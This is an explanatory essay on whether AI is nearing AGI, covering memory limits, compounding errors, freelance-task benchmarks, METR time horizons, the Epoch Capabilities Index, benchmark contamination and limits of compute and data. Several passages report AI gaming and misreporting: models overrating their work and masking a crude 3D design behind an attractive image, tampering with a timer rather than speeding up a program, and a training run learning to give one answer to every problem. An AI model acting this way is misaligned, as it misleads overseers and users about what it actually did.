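Like Molaison, GPT-5 can reason about what is in front of it but doesn't retain it, because its weights don't change however long someone works with it. Patel thinks this failure to retain things, rather than a lack of raw intelligence, is the main obstacle to AGI. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) reports his comparison with learning the saxophone. One child tries to play and fails, then a second reads notes on what the first did wrong and tries. However good the notes become, none of the children will learn to play this way.

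Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. Adam Khoja, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, agrees about the problem but expects a much quicker solution. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that continual learning is the only missing ability that needs a breakthrough, perhaps one as big as the first reasoning models, and that ordinary engineering can supply the rest. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since written in a note to readers of *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that newer models have made him more confident.

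For now, developers have three main substitutes for a memory that lasts:

- A long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, lets it reread the whole record of a job.
- Search lets it look up old conversations or documents.
- Notes let it write down what it will need later.

Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it can overload a model's attention and doesn't work for jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. Search reduces the amount of text, but it only helps if the model detects that there is something to look for. An assistant who has forgotten that a client is allergic to nuts won't think to search for allergies before ordering lunch.

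Chatbots' notes have become more useful. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, earlier models summarised their work whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why an attempted fix had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search the old windows for anything the notes left out. This could let Astra retain many of the facts a new employee picks up, such as where the templates are and which customers pay late.

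It would do less for skills, which people often can't put into words. In the *Continual-ARC* experiment, remembering old puzzles didn't make new ones easier for the model. But people get better at a whole kind of task, often with very little practice. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of learning to drive in a few dozen hours.

The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting a model's weights after release. But a network uses the same weights for many things, so training it on something new can damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small set of weights that changes with experience while the main network stays fixed. Amodei said in August 2025 that developers might train models specifically to learn within their context, or update the weights as a model works. He thought such ideas were close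 to existing ones. If he is right, the obstacle Patel describes could disappear suddenly, because every copy of a model could get the new ability at once.

### Getting a hundred steps right

Small errors may explain why models failed at the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and they can ruin other long jobs too. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the job. Its chance of completing 100 steps is:

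0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

In 2023 LeCun used this kind of calculation against language models in general. He argued that every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, so the chance of a correct answer must shrink exponentially as the answer gets longer. He concluded that developers couldn't fix this without a major redesign. But the reasoning models released since then write far more tokens than GPT-4 did and get more answers right, so at least one of his assumptions must be wrong.

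The main problem is the assumption that a mistake is permanent. If the model notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its chance of completing the job becomes:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

A model that catches most of its mistakes can do as well as one that makes a tenth as many. Catching mistakes is part of what reasoning models do when they write "wait" and go back over a calculation.

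Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its jobs, which are easy, and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, which are hard. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes about 57% of its jobs, rather than the 37% it would complete if its mistakes were spread evenly.

How much recovery helps depends on the work. A programmer can run tests, see that something is broken and undo the last change, but nobody can undo sending a confidential file to the wrong client. Some mistakes are also hard to notice, as when a model misunderstands the request and then carries out every later step correctly. For jobs like these, 37% may be closer to the truth than 90%. Even in software work, where recovery is fairly easy, the jobs that models complete 80% of the time are much shorter than those they complete half the time.

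### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests whether AI can do entire paid freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real assignments in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The AI gets the client's instructions and files, and a project counts as automated if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

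When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects. Within about eight months, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Both figures are about six times the original rate. The index compares agents with specialists, so a typical adult wouldn't necessarily beat Fable 5. Most people couldn't make an animated advertisement at all. A second professional might not score 100% either, because judges would sometimes prefer the first one's work.

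Models did as well on projects that took people a long time as on shorter ones, or even slightly better, which we wouldn't expect from the calculation for 100 steps. The Center for AI Safety notes that models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game, yet finish some hours-long coding jobs in minutes. Success on these projects seems to depend less on length than on whether the job needs something the model is bad at, and several of those things involve sight or hearing.

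Models also tended to overrate their own work. Results improved when a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, but AI inspectors can be too lenient as well. When the researchers tried replacing the human judges with an AI, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model consisted of crude, misshapen blocks. This limits how much a model can recover from its mistakes, because it can't fix those that neither it nor its inspector notices.

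Models do better on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 long professional tasks with verifiable results. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra fourth with 42.6%. Carbon's average score was 77.4%, which suggests that it often got most of a task right without passing. An employer may be happy with a mostly finished report if someone can easily complete it, but not with a payroll that is only mostly correct.

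Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance architect also has to find clients, notice when a couple disagree about what they want, and deal with a builder who ignores the plans. Nobody gives her full instructions for these parts of the job, so they are hard to turn into a benchmark. Early in 2026, Todd thought AI was still worse than almost everyone at dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, and at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

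### Understanding the physical world

LeCun's best-known objection to language models is that text leaves out what everybody knows about the physical world. His example in 2022 was that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He claimed that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about it the following year.

That disproves the example but not necessarily the objection, because people had discussed LeCun's table online, and a model can describe what happens to an object without being able to recognise the same event on video. Meta's IntPhys 2 benchmark tests whether models can distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones in videos. Khoja and Hiscott report that in 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance, though people find such videos easy. This fits LeCun's view that machines need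 to learn from video and other sensory data, as children do.

Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering may be enough to solve the problem, since related abilities are improving quickly. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for the average person. On a test of remembering one's position in a space, the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. These are large gains for 15 months, but we can't tell from them whether a model that can work out how a shape looks when rotated can also predict when a stack of plates is about to fall.

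Marcus's objection applies to more than physics. He argues that language models lack reliable world models, by which he means lasting internal records of what exists and how it behaves, updated as things change. For example, a chatbot can state the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move, which suggests that it isn't keeping track of the board.

Experiments support both him and his critics. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's next moves changed to match. So predicting sequences can produce a world model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the turns that taxis take in Manhattan. The networks gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible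 streets, and the networks did much worse when a few closed roads forced detours. A network can evidently predict well with an inaccurate world model, and the errors may not become obvious until conditions change.

Written notes may offer a way around the problem. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra keeps its model of each game in shorthand notes instead of relying on its weights. This works well when a game has a few fixed rules, but a kitchen has many more things to keep track of, and some of them, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, are difficult to write down.

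*A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skills, so a model could score 100 without being able to wash a glass. But in November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a benchmark in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid robot in household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it has written, and then has to do it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. If models do well, both LeCun's objection and Patel's will look weaker, because notes and code will have been enough for a model to learn a physical skill.

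### Whether a weak ability holds back the rest

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, in which one bad part can hold back the whole however good the others are. They call long context windows and search "capability contortions" because a model uses its strengths to make up for what it can't do, and so looks more general than it is. On this view, even models that reason much better won't overtake people overall until they can learn from experience.

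But people often use such workarounds. They write shopping lists because their memories are unreliable, and use calculators because they are slow at arithmetic. We don't usually say that an accountant who uses a spreadsheet only seems to be good at accounting. If a model can do a job well by searching its old notes, it has made up for its bad memory in that job.

Which view is right therefore depends on how much work needs the missing ability. According to Todd, Hinton defines AGI as AI that can match people at almost every kind of mental work. A model with no musical ability might meet that definition, since most work doesn't involve music, but one that can't learn on the job probably wouldn't, because so many jobs require such learning.

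Employers can also change the work to suit the model. Hospitals already do something similar for nurses, who need sleep, by having each shift write notes for the next, and patients mostly do well. A company could divide a year-long project into short tasks, and a model could overtake people at those tasks one after another without learning to run the project. But some work, such as therapy, is hard to divide, because few people would want a different therapist every week, however good the notes were.

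## How fast the gains have come

Hinton told CNN in December 2025 that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. This is the best-known evidence for his third premise, that models' reasoning is improving fast. The figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's newer estimates of the doubling time are shorter, so Hinton understated the pace on METR's tasks. How much this trend reflects better reasoning depends on the tasks and how METR scores them.

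### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks whose results a program can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
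3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those figures give a b of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 27% of eight-hour tasks.

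The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the task. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR times have about five years' experience on average, so the comparison is with specialists. But these specialists start each task new to the project, as a freelancer might, and someone who already knew it would be faster. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

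### From four minutes to a work week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 (tested in March) | at least 16 hours |
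| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The first four figures come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. GPT-5's horizon is over an hour longer on the larger set than in the first estimate, although the model hadn't changed. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

The last row comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months.

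The doubling time depends on the starting year. In METR's January figures, it was about 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. As a rough check, the increase in the table from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months.

Timing people is the least certain part of the method. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. Counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number shifts the whole trend line up or down without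 changing its slope.

The slope would be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because they would finish sooner and the tasks would count as shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. The problem may be worse in the November update, because most of its human times are estimates.

A doubling may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people two minutes were hardly easier for models than tasks taking half an hour. Models that could do the two-minute tasks could soon do the half-hour ones, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. Models made the easier rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This makes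 progress in 2024 look less impressive than it does on the chart, and progress since then look more impressive.

By early 2026, the tasks were almost too easy to measure the strongest models. METR had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on only a few results. METR therefore calls figures above 16 hours unreliable on this set and gives only a lower bound for Mythos.

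Cheating adds to the uncertainty. A model asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer instead. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs, then has to decide how to score them. The estimated horizon is lower if they count as failures than if they count as successes, and leaving them out means relying on fewer tasks. The estimate METR published in June 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on this choice that METR didn't consider it robust.

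### Succeeding half the time

A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, and the horizon is much shorter at higher rates. Before the March correction, METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. So an employer who needed four successes out of five could give it tasks only about a fourteenth as long.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to this gap. Suppose a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Then:

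success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 4 hours 40 minutes for Opus 4.6. The measured figure is less than a quarter of that, so Opus must fail at quite a few short tasks for reasons other than length. GPT-5's results suggest the same, since it always got a third of the tasks right and always got another third wrong.

METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. Its figures at the time show the time horizon doubling between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 every 4.5 months at 50% and every 5.2 months at 80%, starting from 37 seconds for GPT-4. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model couldn't reach 99%.

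### What the trend would imply for a month of work

The following sum is an illustration, not a forecast. A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6:

167 ÷ 12 = 13.9, which is 3.8 doublings

3.8 × 4 months = 15 months

3.8 × 7 months = 27 months

Counting from February 2026, models would reach a month-long horizon around January 2027 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, around May 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months.

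GPT-6 Astra allows an early check. If its "work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in the seven months after Opus 4.6, or once every four months. But METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks, and a model's horizon can change a good deal from one set to another.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does a similar calculation more carefully. It fits straight lines to the logarithms of METR's horizons, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, and extends the lines to estimate when horizons will reach a day, a week, a month and a year of work. It repeats the calculation with 10,000 random resamplings of the models to see how much the dates depend on which models are included. The resulting range doesn't account for the possibility that METR's tasks are unrepresentative. Most month-long jobs involve working with other people, for example,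 while METR's tasks are self-contained.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark could follow models from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, because a test that is hard enough for Astra would give GPT-4 a score near zero. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a steepness s, then finds the values that best reproduce all the published scores:

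score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch's index can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. If GPT-4 and GPT-5 have no useful test in common, an intermediate model that took both an easy test and a hard one can link their scores. METR's curve has much the same shape, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, whereas Epoch bases a benchmark's difficulty on how well models do on it. The index therefore compares models with one another, not with people. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

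The best score hardly moved for almost a year, from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Then it rose to 142.7 with o1 in December 2024, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 167 with Astra that September. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

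In an earlier analysis, Epoch dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and estimated that progress had been about 90% faster since then. GPT-4's score could be off by four or five points, so the data don't show whether the acceleration began with reasoning models or a little before them.

The index has risen in a roughly straight line since 2024, while METR's horizon has grown exponentially. The two trends are consistent. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 and had a horizon about six doublings longer, so one doubling corresponds to roughly four points. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every three and a half months, which is close to METR's latest estimate.

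But this also means that we can't tell from either shape whether AI is "really" improving exponentially. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the problem to measuring temperature. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but nobody has a scale for ability whose units are equal in this way. We can say that Astra is better than GPT-5, and that the gap between them on the index is about as large as the gap between two other models, but not that Astra is twice as capable.

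### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own version of the index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks these models settle the matter, because on public models alone one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

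Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also stresses that METR measured the speed-up using scores on well-specified tests.

Epoch's scores show that Anthropic's public models also improved faster. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by 22 points a year up to Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, so Anthropic was partly catching up. The best score from any company rose by only about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5, hardly faster than before. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according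 to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These figures suggest that progress across the industry was fast and steady, and that any doubling of its pace was limited to one company or to models the public couldn't use.

### Benchmarks that wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly models can go from failing most of a single benchmark to solving nearly all of it. It is the hardest part of a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

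This looks far more dramatic than the rise in Epoch's index, which went up by about 20 points over the same period, close to its usual rate. Under the index's formula, if a benchmark's problems are all about equally difficult, a model scores very little until its capability gets near their level of difficulty, and almost full marks soon after passing it. The steep rise in scores therefore partly reflects how similar in difficulty the problems were. It also can't continue past 100%, even if models keep improving.

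Epoch released a corrected version of the test in June 2026, which fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty answers may have held down the early scores, but they can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58%, far above the early score of 5%.

Faulty questions were a bigger problem for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies had been competing on. In February 2026 OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models most often failed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

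Those two faults can mask each other's effect on scores. About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were faulty, so a model that wrote correct code every time might score only 84%. A model that had seen the original solutions could score higher by reproducing the details the faulty tests required. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better recall of the solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September.

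METR keeps its tasks private partly to avoid contamination, and Epoch's index is less vulnerable to it than any single test because it combines many. But an index can't remove an error that skews most of its benchmarks the same way. If developers train their models on problems resembling all the popular tests, every score will rise faster than the models' usefulness.

### Test tasks and real work

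METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could take over, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. Its tasks, like the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, leave out the vaguer parts of a job. In METR's original study, models did worse on tasks it called messier, and none succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Models in 2026 would do better, but METR also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

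METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to fields beyond software, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could manage week-long tasks in one field but only minutes of work in another.

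The best evidence about real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates of AI agents on tasks that its own researchers assigned:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were succeeding about half the time on jobs of two to four hours, while the horizon in METR's tests was about a work week, more than ten times as long. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

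In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success. Faisal reports Naam's horizons for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

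Naam is right about the size of the gap, but OpenAI's table gives some reason to doubt that agents are improving much more slowly at real work. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks of 2 to 4 hours and 35% of tasks of 4 to 8 hours. If another doubling in length lowered success to about 25%, agents in October would have done slightly better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than they did in March on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. The length of task they could do at that success rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, which is close to METR's rate. Naam's figures are for a higher success rate and a shorter period, so both findings could be correct. Neither is very secure. Researchers tend to hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would make progress look slower, but they may also learn which jobs to keep for themselves, which would make it look faster.

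### How much of the improvement is reasoning

Most of these measures mix reasoning with knowledge and tool use. To fix a bug, a model has to know the programming language, run the tests and work out the cause, and a higher score doesn't show which of these it got better at.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to think that better reasoning accounts for much of the gains. Models seemed to fail more often at stringing many steps together than for lack of the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. The study attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, recovery from mistakes, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. But catching one's own mistakes is only partly what people mean by reasoning, and a careful worker of average intelligence might be better at it than a brilliant one.

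Epoch's scores allow a cleaner comparison, because some companies released versions of a model with and without reasoning training at about the same time. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, and R1 scored 139.7 against V3's 133.1. The "thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025 scored 5.7 points higher than the version without reasoning training. Google's early attempt with Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only one point. Models without reasoning training were improving by 6 points a year, so the DeepSeek and Qwen gains were each equal to about a year of progress. Reasoning training adds few facts, so most of that gain probably came from better reasoning. However, the index includes many maths and programming tests, and the gain would be smaller if it included more history.

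FrontierMath comes closer to testing reasoning alone, because its problems are original and a model can't look up the answers, though solving them still takes a specialist's knowledge of the field. The ARC-AGI games require much less knowledge, and scores on them rose from under 1% to above 60% within six months on the same harness. So for problems with a definite answer, Hinton's third premise is true even after allowing for everything else these tests measure.

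Gains are much less certain on problems without a checkable answer. METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR's researchers could use in their own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on such open-ended tasks.

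Models made some progress even at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, when every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But two ratings based on a handful of tasks are not enough to calculate a doubling time, or to tell how many more improvements of that size models would need before a researcher would choose their design over a colleague's.

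## Whether the gains will continue

Hinton's fourth premise is that chatbots will keep improving for long enough to close the gap. Past scores can't establish this, because a trend lasts only as long as its causes. The gains since 2023 came from more computing power, more text, training on problems with checkable answers, longer chains of thought and better methods. AI now helps to find those methods. Each of these sources of improvement could run short at a different time.

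### Computing power, money and electricity

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That August, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch asked whether this growth could last until 2030. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. They expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by the supply of advanced chips.

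In 2025 Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Few places have that much spare power, and adding power lines or gas turbines can take years. Developers can spread one run over several sites, since copies of a network only need to exchange their corrections, but this requires very fast connections between the sites.

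Money may be a firmer limit. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, and they expected it to pass $1 billion by 2027. If the cost kept growing at that rate from $1 billion in 2027, one run would cost about $190 billion in 2033 and $1.1 trillion in 2035.

So far, revenue has grown even faster than costs. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. The group expects five- to sevenfold growth from now on. Even fivefold growth couldn't last long, because a company that took in $50 billion a year would be taking in $6 trillion a year after three years, around a twentieth of the world economy.

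Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, expects demand for computers to hold up. In the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that the world will need vastly more of them because they now generate each answer anew, whereas they used to retrieve material people had already recorded. His company sells the chips these computers use, but his reasoning is sound as long as customers find the answers worth paying for.

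If growth in computing slows, the gains will probably slow too, but they won't stop. AI Futures assumes that each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of points to Epoch's capabilities index, and that better methods add more. On that assumption, if training computation doubled each year instead of growing 4.5-fold, its yearly contribution to the index would fall by a little over half. Better methods might also come more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test them.

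### The supply of human text

A bigger network needs more text to learn from, and the supply of human writing is limited. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. They revised this in 2024, partly because filtered web pages had turned out to be good training material. They then estimated that the usable public stock was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

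Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that stock. If the largest training sets grew 2.5-fold a year from 2024, they would reach the full 300 trillion around the middle of 2027.

Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text four times was almost as good as training on four times as much text, but that further passes helped less and less. Developers can also train on text that models write. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of a model learned only from the previous generation's output, rare facts and phrasings disappeared first, and eventually the text became nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage was limited if developers kept the human text and added the models' text to it.

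Running out of human-written text would limit models' knowledge more than their reasoning. After 2024, practice on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning without requiring more of that text. The best models were still improving in 2026, the earliest year Villalobos thought the text might run out. However, Eli Lifland of AI Futures suspects that data shortages will delay progress somewhat where developers can't fully rely on artificial data.

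### Learning from contradictions

Hinton told the Sana AI Summit in May 2026 that models "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data". He said that if a model reasons from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts something else it believes, it can learn from the contradiction. He added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees, as Lichtenberg reports.

His comparison was with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which began by imitating expert players and surpassed them by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

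But a contradiction doesn't determine which belief is wrong, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won each game. Suppose a model believes that all mammals give birth to live young, that the platypus is a mammal, and that the platypus lays eggs. These can't all be true. The model could fix the problem by giving up the first belief, which is false. It could also make its beliefs consistent by deciding that the platypus is a reptile, but then it would keep the false belief and add another.

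Hinton could reply that a model has millions of other beliefs. If these include the beliefs that the platypus has fur and feeds its young on milk, calling it a reptile creates new contradictions. So if most of a model's beliefs are true and its mistakes are scattered, making its beliefs consistent should usually correct the mistakes. This is less likely to work when the mistakes support each other. Eighteenth-century chemists had a fairly coherent theory that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn, and they needed careful weighing as well as reasoning to find out that it was wrong.

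Several experiments have tested parts of the idea. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a consistent pattern in a network's internal activity, meaning that if it gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it gave the opposite statement about 10%. They used no correct answers, yet the patterns they found predicted the truth slightly better than the models' replies did. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that this method could easily fail. When they added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, the method found a pattern that was perfectly consistent but indicated which word had been added instead of whether the review was favourable.

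Others have used consistency as a reward. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen maths model answer each problem many times, then rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. Its score on the 2024 AIME roughly tripled, though it was never given the correct answers. Part of this gain may be specific to Qwen models, since even random rewards improved one of them. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues tried a similar method that year and trained for longer. At first their model improved about as much as it did when rewarded for correct answers, but later its performance collapsed, because it had learned to maximise agreement by giving the same final answer to every problem.

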